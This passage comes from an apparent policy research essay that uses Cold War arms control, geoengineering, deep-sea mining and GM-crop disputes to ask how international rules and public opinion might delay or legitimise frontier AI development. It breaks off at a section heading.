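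In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said the United States was ready to match the small secret nuclear tests it accused China and Russia of conducting (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). A month later another official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). On 9 October Daryl Kimball said no state was openly violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

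The United States accuses China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Yeaw said instruments in Kazakhstan recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that China had probably muffled it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the allegations "outright lies". The treaty's monitoring organisation found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but its network can only detect explosions equal to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Kimball considers the available data inconclusive.

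Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but the United States is one of the nine countries keeping it from taking effect. Meanwhile, the United States has tried to improve its own ability to detect nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test.

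Monitoring has made large nuclear tests very hard to hide, but it is much less able to rule out tiny ones. The American threat to resume testing is based on alleged explosions that nobody has independently confirmed.

### The 1972 limits on missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Its negotiators feared that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty let each country defend two small areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and the two governments reduced the limit to one area in 1974. It also banned the development and testing of defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers.

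At first the United States gave up little under the treaty. In the mid-1970s it abandoned even the missile defence that the treaty allowed, less because of the treaty than because the system was expensive, vulnerable to attack and easy to fool with decoys.

The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed complaints in private. Neither side could overrule the other. In one case the United States objected that the Soviet Union was operating air-defence radars during missile-defence tests, which might have helped turn them into forbidden missile-defence radars. The Soviet Union stopped soon afterwards. The two governments reportedly agreed on a definition of the forbidden activity in 1978 and added to it in 1985.

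Consultation seems to have changed Soviet practice in that case, though the change required little sacrifice. The dispute over the much larger radar near Krasnoyarsk took years to settle, even though the United States backed up the discussions with threats.

### Reagan's new reading of the treaty

In 1983 President Reagan called for a nationwide missile defence, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The planners hoped to use lasers and other weapons in orbit, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned testing space-based defences. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed testing and development of defences based on new physical principles.

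This claim depended on the treaty's definition of a missile-defence system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Under the older reading, these were examples, so the ban on testing in space also applied to lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the list as complete, which left lasers outside the ban. He also argued that a statement attached to the treaty, which mentioned future systems, must permit governments to develop and test them.

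The Soviet Union objected to the new reading of the treaty, as did several NATO allies and the treaty's chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith. Secretary of State George Shultz soon promised that the United States would keep to the older reading in practice, though he insisted that the new one was legally justified. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* attributes his promise to NATO criticism. The allies had no veto over American tests, so this is a fairly good example of objections changing a policy.

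### How Congress used the treaty

In early 1987 press leaks suggested that the administration might expand its tests after all. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan of a constitutional confrontation. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 after the Nixon administration explained that it covered new technologies. Nunn believed a president could not change that meaning alone. Sofaer had claimed that the Senate's records supported the new reading, but he had to withdraw the claim, and he blamed young lawyers on his staff.

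Nunn and another Democratic senator, Carl Levin, proposed banning space tests of weapons such as lasers unless Congress approved them. Their committee backed the proposal 12 to 8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes for ‘Star Wars’ Curbs*. The full Senate later voted 58 to 38 against paying for expanded tests, according to the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* said that Reagan's advisers would recommend a veto.

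Reagan still needed a defence budget, and in November he and Congress compromised. Section 225 of *Public Law 100-180* (1987) let the Pentagon fund only those missile-defence tests that were consistent with a report its SDI office had sent to Congress that April. The section does not mention the treaty, so Reagan could sign the law without giving up his legal argument.

The dispute returned in 1988, when Reagan vetoed a defence bill because of its restrictions on SDI funding, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal*. The law Congress then passed still had a section on the development and testing of missile defences, and later Congresses approved similar limits with much less argument.

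The 1987 law also barred the Pentagon from testing a particular anti-satellite missile against an object in space unless the Soviet Union tested such a weapon first. The ABM Treaty did not cover anti-satellite weapons, so Congress could evidently stop tests by controlling funding alone. For SDI, the treaty gave Nunn a detailed standard for deciding which tests to stop and an argument that the president was ignoring the Senate.

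### How much the treaty delayed

The older reading of the ABM Treaty seems to have stopped few planned tests. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told him in a secret memo, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, that this reading "suffices" for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress fully funded it.

However, Nitze also wanted to tell Congress that the programme's limits showed how carefully officials were staying within the treaty. If officials had designed the programme to comply, the treaty had already ruled out some tests before anyone proposed them. Comparing the plan with what happened later would miss this effect.

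Supporters of SDI thought the treaty was holding the program back. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* claimed that the older reading of the treaty was stopping scientists from building on early successes. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan wanted to start testing components in the 1989 budget year, which would have required the new reading. By the time the House renewed the limits in 1988, he had no plans to start these tests within the next year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Force Reagan to Abide by Arms Treaties*. Congress may have persuaded him to wait, or the components may not have been ready.

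The technology was far from ready. In 1987 the American Physical Society estimated that one type of laser under study was about 10,000 times too weak to shoot down missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes SDI at that time as a research programme in which nothing had been tested enough to deploy. Former defence secretary Harold Brown estimated that protecting the population against an improving Soviet arsenal could cost $100–200 billion a year. Congress let the Pentagon spend about $3.6 billion on SDI in the 1988 budget year.

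Congress later became keener on missile defence. It called for a single site with 100 interceptors, which the treaty allowed, and for talks to loosen the treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, because he wanted a defence against attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The United States left the treaty in June 2002.

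In 2004, two years after withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska as part of a nationwide defence, which the treaty had banned. The treaty had therefore probably delayed a ground-based defence. But two decades after withdrawal, the United States still had no missile interceptors in orbit. Cost and technical difficulty are better explanations than the treaty for why the space weapons Reagan wanted went undeployed for so long.

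### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop quickly. Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

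Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show which policies are unlikely to work for AI. The Cold War limits are most useful for showing what is unlikely to work, because AI lacks several of the conditions that helped them.

Other countries' instruments can detect large nuclear explosions, but weapons laboratories are much easier to hide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite a treaty against them. The treaty had no inspections, and the programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it. Frontier AI falls between these cases, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing. Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect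 than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in a 2023 study that Hatz discusses, and thought AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early. The test ban offers some support for starting early, because its monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. Governments could likewise build ways to monitor AI chips before they agree on a limit, but they should still expect disputes about sites too small to detect.

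The condition that holds best for AI is the small number of builders. A few companies in two countries do most frontier training, much as a few states did nearly all nuclear testing. But a test ban left each country with the knowledge it already had, so the United States kept its lead. A cap on training would erode the American lead in AI, so realists would expect Washington to refuse it.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to keep the United States dominant. China could object for the same reason to an AI freeze or other limit that preserved the American lead.

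Doubts about military value made the Cold War limits on nuclear testing and missile defence easier to accept, but such doubts are mostly absent for AI. By 1992 the United States had little to learn from another nuclear explosion, and SDI's lasers did not work well enough to be weapons. Frontier training produces models that customers pay for and governments want. The ABM Treaty lasted while a nationwide defence looked impractical, and the United States left once its president wanted to build one. An AI limit could be similarly fragile if each new generation of models made the next look more valuable.

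If only public release were limited, AI companies would probably continue development internally, much as countries continued testing nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 treaty.

Control of funds, the other condition, is mostly missing for frontier AI. The Pentagon could not carry out an SDI test unless Congress voted money for it, but AI companies can continue with money from investors and customers if Congress does nothing. Opponents would need a new law to restrict them, and a president who disagreed could veto it without losing a budget he needed. Congress would have more power over a frontier programme that the government funded.

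Nunn could also rely on a precise treaty that the Senate had approved. American legislators have no such treaty for frontier AI. The United States has not ratified the Council of Europe convention, and the Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds. A ratified treaty with clear limits on training could help legislators challenge a president who tried to weaken those limits, even if no international body could enforce it.

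## Geoengineering, deep-sea mining and genetically modified crops

Governments ran the nuclear tests and missile programmes of the Cold War. Companies and researchers have usually planned the work in geoengineering, deep-sea mining and genetically modified crops, as they do in frontier AI, and some of them could move to a more welcoming country.

### Two decisions on geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. One method is to fertilise the sea with iron so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Another is to spread particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

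In 2008 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that nearly every country has joined but the United States has not, called on governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until it had an adequate scientific basis. They made an exception for small-scale research in coastal waters. In 2010 they extended the call to other kinds of climate geoengineering, except for small studies in a controlled setting. These decisions are not legally binding, though campaigners call them a moratorium.

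Eight months after the first decision, a German icebreaker was carrying 48 scientists, most of them Indian, to the Scotia Sea near Antarctica for an experiment called LOHAFEX. They planned to spread 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres. Environmental groups protested that this would violate the 2008 decision, which Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, had brokered, according to DW. His ministry demanded an immediate halt. Gabriel wrote to the research minister that the experiment "destroys Germany's credibility" (PlanetArk, 2009). The research ministry then suspended it and asked for an independent assessment, according to Nature's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (2009).

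The institute in charge insisted that the experiment complied with the convention. Its director told *Nature* that the German Federal Environment Ministry had raised no objections when it first heard of the plans in 2008. The research ministry approved the experiment on 26 January 2009. The environment ministry still maintained, in *Federal Environment Ministry regrets approval by Federal Research Ministry* (2009), that the experiment conflicted with the decision because it was not in coastal waters and nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring.

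The suspension had begun by 14 January, so it lasted about 12 days. But the ship was not due to arrive until the end of that week, so the scientists lost ten days at most.

The 2008 decision almost certainly contributed to this short delay, since both the campaigners and the environment ministry based their case on it. But it could not determine what happened next, because another ministry controlled the project and accepted a different reading of the text.

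The decisions may have had a larger effect by discouraging scientists from proposing new experiments. More than a decade later, LOHAFEX was still the last big research experiment of its kind. But its algae sent little carbon to the deep sea, which also gave scientists a reason to lose interest.

In 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a private company owned by an Indigenous village in British Columbia, ignored the decisions. It spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada, five times the amount planned for LOHAFEX, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Canada was a member of the convention, but the company had its own money and a chartered ship, and the public learned of the project only months afterwards. Canadian investigators searched the company's offices in 2013, when it was too late to delay the project.

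### A balloon test in Sweden

In 2021 researchers at Harvard University planned to fly a high-altitude balloon near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The flight would only have tested equipment for SCoPEx, a project to study particles that reflect sunlight. *Dimming the midnight sun* (Oksanen 2023) describes how the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, found out about the flight and joined Swedish environmental groups in publicly demanding that the researchers cancel it.

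Opponents did use the international texts. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* reminded Sweden that it had helped lead the convention to its decisions. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, campaigners also argued that the project violated the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent under a UN declaration on Indigenous peoples, which is not binding either.

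The texts mattered less than they had in Germany. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* stressed that the technology itself could be catastrophic. The letter to the Swedish government accepted that the main danger was a slide towards using the technology, rather than the research. It was also doubtful whether the 2010 decision covered a balloon that would release nothing.

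The Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch site, called the test off in March 2021. It could refuse the flight for any reason, so the opponents did not have to win the legal argument. Goering (2021) reports that advocacy groups credited the cancellation to pressure from the Saami and environmentalists. Harvard could have tried again in the United States, which is not a party to the convention, but it ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

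In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico. When the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, the company moved its launches to Nevada. A weather balloon needs little equipment or staff, so a ban in one country barely hindered the company.

### Deep-sea mining without finished rules

Large areas of the Pacific seabed are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie outside any country's waters, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining under the control of the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has 172 member states, plus the European Union and a few others, but the United States has not joined.

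The Authority has issued rules for exploration but not for mining. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), its members have been drafting the mining rules, known as the mining code, since 2014. They still disagree about how to price environmental damage, how to share profits and how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land.

Companies that work through the Authority need its approval before they mine, and nobody is mining while its members negotiate. Slow negotiations therefore have much the same effect as a moratorium. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause, but they have not persuaded the other members to adopt one.

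The Authority's founding rules also contain a provision that limits delay. A member state that plans to apply for permission to mine can demand that the Authority finish its rules within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, used this provision in the summer of 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code.

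Nauru's notice set a deadline for a negotiation that had none, but it did not lead to mining. The legal effect of missing the deadline was unclear, and most members did not want anyone to mine before the code was ready. The company delayed its application, then announced in March 2025 that it would apply to the American government instead.

By early December 2026, three years and five months had passed since the deadline. This is an upper limit on the delay since then, because the company might not have been ready to mine in 2023. In November 2026, it was still developing its commercial collection system and had not secured plants to process the nodules.

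Other companies have slowed down too. The chair of the Authority's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned. The contractors blamed the lack of mining rules. A company short of money would also rather blame the regulator, but their underspending is better evidence of a delay than complaints alone.

Cost and technical difficulty probably explain much of the delay in deep-sea mining. Since 1980, a US law has allowed American companies to seek government permits to mine the international seabed without needing the Authority's permission, yet nobody mined under that law for more than four decades. Companies may also have worried that other countries would not recognise their right to the metals.

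### The American route around the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for both the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier application. Its sister companies hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of this area.

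Switching to American law was easy for the company because it could still seek to mine the same nodules. The law requires an American applicant, but a foreign company can apply through an American subsidiary. The company also kept its older contracts. Greenpeace alleged at the Authority's July meeting that the sister companies had used those contracts to collect data for the American application.

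The Authority has had trouble responding. It asked its technical commission to look for breaches of the contracts, and two of the sister companies sued. One wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, according to TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. In July 2026 an international tribunal ordered the Authority to give both companies the information they had requested about its inquiries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The Authority extended a disputed exploration contract the same month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

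In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that the United States still has duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, because customary international law imposes them even on countries outside the treaty. He calls it "referential arbitrage" when a state leaves an institution but remains bound by rules that refer to it. He suggests that the Authority's Council ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion. In July, the wider membership discussed requesting one but could not agree.

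Mathlouthi also writes that the United States has begun to license commercial mining in the Pacific, but that claim was premature. In July American officials told the Authority that they had approved no applications. In September conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an application to explore, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Certification advances an application but does not grant a licence.

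NOAA expected to decide on the combined application by mid-December 2026, about six weeks later than planned. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes this as a decision on the licence and permit themselves. But PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a conservative opinion piece that supports the project, explains, citing a company filing, that NOAA will decide only on certification.

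According to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*, NOAA must then publish a draft environmental study, take comments and finish the study before it decides on the permits. The company expected the process to end by March 2027. A certification in mid-December would leave about 15 weeks for these steps, and a lawsuit could prolong them.

American law also creates obstacles to deep-sea mining in American waters, where the Authority has no power. On 19 November the government auctioned two mining leases near American Samoa for $3 million each. Three days earlier, a court had ordered officials to examine the risk to endangered species more thoroughly, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (2026). Opponents want judges to cancel the leases. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration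 sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) notes that the leases allow exploration, but mining would need further approval.

No company was mining the deep seabed commercially when the auction took place. The American route has not yet ended the delay, but it has changed who can extend it. Instead of waiting for 172 countries to agree, a company that leaves the Authority's process needs a permit from one agency that wants to issue them, and must then withstand any legal challenge in American courts.

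The possibility of mining outside the Authority also puts pressure on it to finish its rules. Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, wanted a mining code by the end of 2026, partly to make that option less attractive, according to Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*. The members ended their July session without one. Those who want a long pause have a difficult choice, because finished rules would let companies apply to mine, but further delay may encourage more of them to apply to the US government instead. Three other companies have already applied for US exploration licences.

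### Approval delays for genetically modified crops

Companies that sell genetically modified crops in Europe need approval for each one. In June 1999, several European governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing these products. The EU approved no new ones until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a type of sweet maize. The pause lasted almost five years, far longer than any delay to an AI model that the Centre for the Governance of AI has recorded.

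The United States, Canada and Argentina, where farmers grew most of the world's modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The WTO's agreement on food, plant and animal safety requires members to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The US government's trade office (USTR) argued that the Europeans had stalled more than 25 products, some since 1998. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, the European Commission denied that there had ever been a ban on safe products and pointed to more than 30 that it had approved.

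In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003. The period ends in August 2003 because that is when the WTO set up the panel (WTO 2006). Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains that the panel found the moratorium had kept the EU from finishing individual approvals on time, but did not treat it as a safety measure in its own right. According to IISD, the panel found undue delay for 24 products and insufficient scientific evidence for several countries' own bans on products that the EU had approved.

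In this dispute, an international institution pressed for faster deployment, but its rules required only a decision, not approval. Critics of the ruling stressed this limit, and the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* argues that governments might still be able to justify a moratorium in some circumstances.

The ruling cannot have ended the moratorium, because approvals had restarted more than two years earlier. The panel therefore made no recommendation about the moratorium. The complaint may have hurried the Europeans, who approved the maize a year after it was filed. But they had also just adopted the labelling and tracing rules that the blocking governments had demanded, which would explain the timing equally well.

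Even with faster approvals, European farmers have grown few modified crops besides one insect-resistant maize, which the EU approved in 1998. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation themselves. The WTO also had no power over consumers, many of whom did not want modified food.

Some developers left Europe. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing crops intended solely for the European market, where it said too many people rejected the technology. European rules had slowed sales in that market, but BASF could continue its research for farmers in the Americas.

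### Consent before the first shipment

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty in force since 2003, gives importing countries a stronger right than the right to be consulted. Before a company first sends living modified organisms such as seeds to a member country for planting, the country must receive a notice with a risk assessment. It normally has 270 days to approve the import, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If it does not answer, the exporter cannot treat its silence as consent. The treaty calls this procedure "advance informed agreement".

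The Cartagena Protocol's import approval procedure can delay a genetically modified crop by nine months or more in the importing country, but it does not limit research or planting anywhere else. It also does not cover modified grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up much of the trade. The United States, Canada and Argentina never ratified the protocol. When the EU relied on it in the WTO dispute, the panel ruled that it did not have to apply a treaty that the complaining countries had not joined.

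It is hard to tell how much delay the protocol has caused, because countries worried about modified crops could have required permits without it. Europe's example may also have influenced them. According to UNCTAD, the United States told the WTO panel that the European moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade and research. If so, a moratorium in one large market helped delay deployment in countries with no legal duty to follow it. But the United States was trying to win a case, so its claim needs independent support.

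### What made the delays last

The table compares the cases. The delays it gives for seabed mining and the crop moratorium are upper limits based on the dates, because other causes may account for part of each.

| Case | Legal force | Length of delay | Way round | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOHAFEX, 2009 | Non-binding decision | About 12 days, of which at most ten at the site | The research ministry accepted a different reading | A quarrel between two ministries |
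| Iron off Canada, 2012 | Non-binding decisions | None | The company went ahead with its own money and a chartered ship | Not applicable |
| SCoPEx balloon, 2021 | Non-binding decisions and declaration | The flight never took place | A launch in the United States, which Harvard did not use | Local protest and fears about the technology |
| Seabed mining | Treaty binding on the Authority's members | Up to three years and five months after the missed deadline | An American permit, not yet granted | Cost and unfinished equipment |
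| European crop approvals, 1999–2004 | Binding EU approval rules, with WTO rules against undue delay | Almost five years | Sales and research in other countries | Public distrust and the wait for labelling rules |
| Cartagena Protocol | Binding on members | 270 days or more for a first shipment | Food and feed exemption, or sales to non-members | Importing countries' own laws |

The non-binding decisions on geoengineering mattered only when opponents could take them to someone who could stop the project. In Germany that was a ministry in a government that had promoted the decision, and in Sweden it was the owner of a launch site. Both were sensitive to domestic criticism. The same decisions did not delay the Canadian company, because it did not seek permission from anyone who might have refused.

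This suggests that summit pledges on AI will delay a model mainly when opponents can cite them to someone who controls something the developer needs, such as chips, money or market access.

The longest delays occurred where companies needed approval and the authorities did not give it. In those cases, disagreement among governments prolongs the delay. American frontier developers need no such approval, so they can continue while governments disagree. A stalled negotiation over AI rules would therefore delay AI development or deployment only if governments had first agreed that developers must wait for the result.

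The developers that changed jurisdiction had somewhere else to operate and could move cheaply. The Metals Company needed only a subsidiary and a government that wanted the metals, and Make Sunsets needed only a new place to launch balloons. BASF's move was more expensive, but its customers were already in the Americas. Harvard had a legal alternative but did not use it, perhaps because a university has more to lose from public anger than a start-up does.

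Most frontier AI developers are already based in the more permissive jurisdiction, so they can avoid a European rule on releases without moving. An American limit on training would be harder to avoid, because a data centre is much more difficult to move than a weather balloon.

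## How international law and endorsements move public opinion

The campaigners who stopped the Swedish balloon flight had no legal power over it, but the people in charge cared about criticism at home. If international rules make such criticism stronger, they could delay frontier AI even when nobody enforces them. International bodies could also speed it up, because people may object less to a plan that such a body has approved.

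### Helping opponents or reassuring the public

Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, models a government that wants to win elections. Whether it keeps an agreement depends on how many votes the agreement's beneficiaries can swing and how much they know about what the government is doing. An institution can help inform them. Suppose voters want developers to let outsiders test each model before release. They can complain about a skipped test only if they know about it, and a public register of tests would let them find out.

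Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties work best when people inside a country organise around them. *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree, 2020) recounts one of her examples. In 1999 Israel's high court ruled against the security forces in a torture case, and activists used the UN convention against torture to press parliament not to overrule the court. The activists already opposed torture, but the treaty gave them a standard that their own government had accepted, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for the senators who resisted Reagan's missile tests.

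Opponents of compliance can organise too. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) credits Stephen Chaudoin with the point that theories of how international law moves public opinion tend to overlook the people who would lose if the government complied. For frontier AI, these include some of the world's richest companies, which would probably notice a proposed limit long before most voters did.

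The opposite prediction is that international review would legitimize a model. Most people cannot judge whether a model is safe, so they may rely on someone who can. If experts from twenty countries, including rivals of the developer's home country, examined a model and raised no objection, worried voters could reasonably feel reassured.

Both predictions can be right, because an institution can either approve a plan or criticise it. The balance between the two effects depends on how often it does each. A review body that passed nearly every model would mostly help developers.

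Researchers have stronger evidence that international law changes public opinion than they have about why it does. *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators*, a study of attitudes to wartime violence, lists three possible routes: law may give citizens new information, make an existing belief more legitimate, or encourage people to put pressure on their government. According to the study, there is little reliable evidence that distinguishes between these routes.

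### How opposition at home can help a negotiator

Domestic opposition also affects what governments can agree on. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one level and with domestic legislators and interest groups at the other. A deal will last only if it is acceptable at both levels.

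Suppose two governments are negotiating how many days' notice a developer must give before releasing a model. The first prefers a short period but would accept up to 90 days. The second prefers a long one and would refuse anything below 30, so they could settle anywhere from 30 to 90 days. If the first government's legislature would reject anything above 40 days, the two sides have to settle between 30 and 40. Opposition at home has then strengthened the first government's negotiator, because that range is close to what the government wanted. But if the legislature would reject anything above 20 days, no deal is possible.

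Public alarm about AI could help the second government in the same way. If its voters would not accept less than 60 days, the possible range becomes 60 to 90. Its negotiator has to convince the other side that voters would really reject a lower number, and every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate how firm voters are.

Putnam also noticed that foreign pressure can "reverberate" within a country and change which deals its people will accept. He expected this to make agreement easier in some cases and, because people may resent the pressure, harder in others.

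### Security Council approval of force

The longest record of international endorsements concerns war. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied American presidents' approval ratings during military disputes between states from 1945 to 2001. Presidents often become more popular during such disputes, an effect scholars call a rally. After accounting for other influences, Chapman and Reiter found that Security Council support increased the rally by up to nine percentage points.

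This is a large effect, but the Council does not choose which wars to support at random. It may be more likely to endorse a response to a blatant invasion, and Americans may be more likely to favour that response whatever the Council does. Statistical controls may not fully remove this selection effect. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, also note that scholars disagree about when the rally occurs and whether it is real. They analysed 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries and found that military disputes on average lowered leaders' approval.

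Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random who hears about the endorsement. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) combined survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention, and concluded that international institutions influence public support for the use of force. They argue that an institution's endorsement is like a second doctor's agreement, which matters most to people who do not fully trust the first doctor. By the same reasoning, an international panel's approval of an AI model would most reassure people who distrust the company that built it.

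Governments behave as if international approval is valuable. A Security Council resolution needs only nine of fifteen votes and no veto, yet states planning to intervene abroad routinely seek unanimity and make substantial concessions to get it.

### Telling people that a policy breaks the rules

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, ran an experiment in two national surveys in the United States. He chose torture as a hard test because many people think national security should come first on that issue. Information about international legal commitments still measurably changed support for torture, and the change was largest where the pressure to use torture was greatest.

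Wallace also varied the kind of agreement. Whether the rules were binding made little difference, but people responded more to precise rules and to rules that a third party would enforce. If this carries over to AI, the Seoul commitments' vagueness may limit their effect on public opinion more than their voluntary status does. If a company promises to assess risks during training "as appropriate", it is hard to show that it broke the promise. Opponents could much more easily point to a violation of a limit of 10²⁴ operations checked by outside inspectors. However, Wallace's experiment was about torture, a moral question on which many people have strong feelings, and they may not feel the same way about training limits.

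Criticism from abroad can also shift public opinion. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, reports experiments on national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that relies on social pressure. Respondents became more supportive of compliance when foreign countries shamed the United States. Shaming worked better against a country that had partly complied, which is roughly the position of an AI company that has published a safety framework and then weakened it.

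These results seem to depend on people not having made up their minds. In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2014) ran an experiment in which some respondents learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement. People who already supported or opposed trade restrictions hardly reacted, and only those with no opinion on trade cared much about the broken promise.

Chaudoin's result suggests that an AI agreement might influence many people at first, because they have no settled view on how developers should train models. But these people are also less likely to write to a legislator or change their vote over the issue. If AI policy becomes a familiar party dispute, an agreement will probably be able to persuade fewer people.

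### A backlash in Turkey

Most of these experiments took place in North America, and one in Turkey found the opposite. Cope and Crabtree worked with a Turkish polling firm to interview 1,335 people face to face over two days in September 2017. Interviewers described a hypothetical government decision to close the border to new Syrian refugees, then asked respondents to rate their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

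One randomly chosen group heard nothing more. A second heard that international law obliged Turkey to accept the refugees, and a third that it did not. A fourth heard that Turkey had promised other countries to accept refugees, and a fifth that many other countries had accepted them. Cope and Crabtree expected the legal duty to reduce support for closing the border. Instead, average support was 4.26 in the group that heard about the duty, about 0.25 higher than in the group that heard nothing more. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread.

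With about 260 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.4 because of sampling error alone. About 81% of respondents already supported closing the border, which left little room for an increase. Most of the effect came from supporters of President Erdoğan's nationalist party and people with less education. Cope and Crabtree attribute the effect to long-standing resentment of international bodies that many Turks regard as run by the West.

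Refugee law requires a country to spend money on foreigners, so it may provoke more resentment than a rule about AI would. But Cope and Crabtree cite another experiment that found a similar backlash in Israel, though not in India. American politicians who reject international rules on AI, as Trump has, appeal to much the same feeling. Hearing that an international agreement requires a delay might lead their supporters to oppose the delay.

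### When officials attack a treaty

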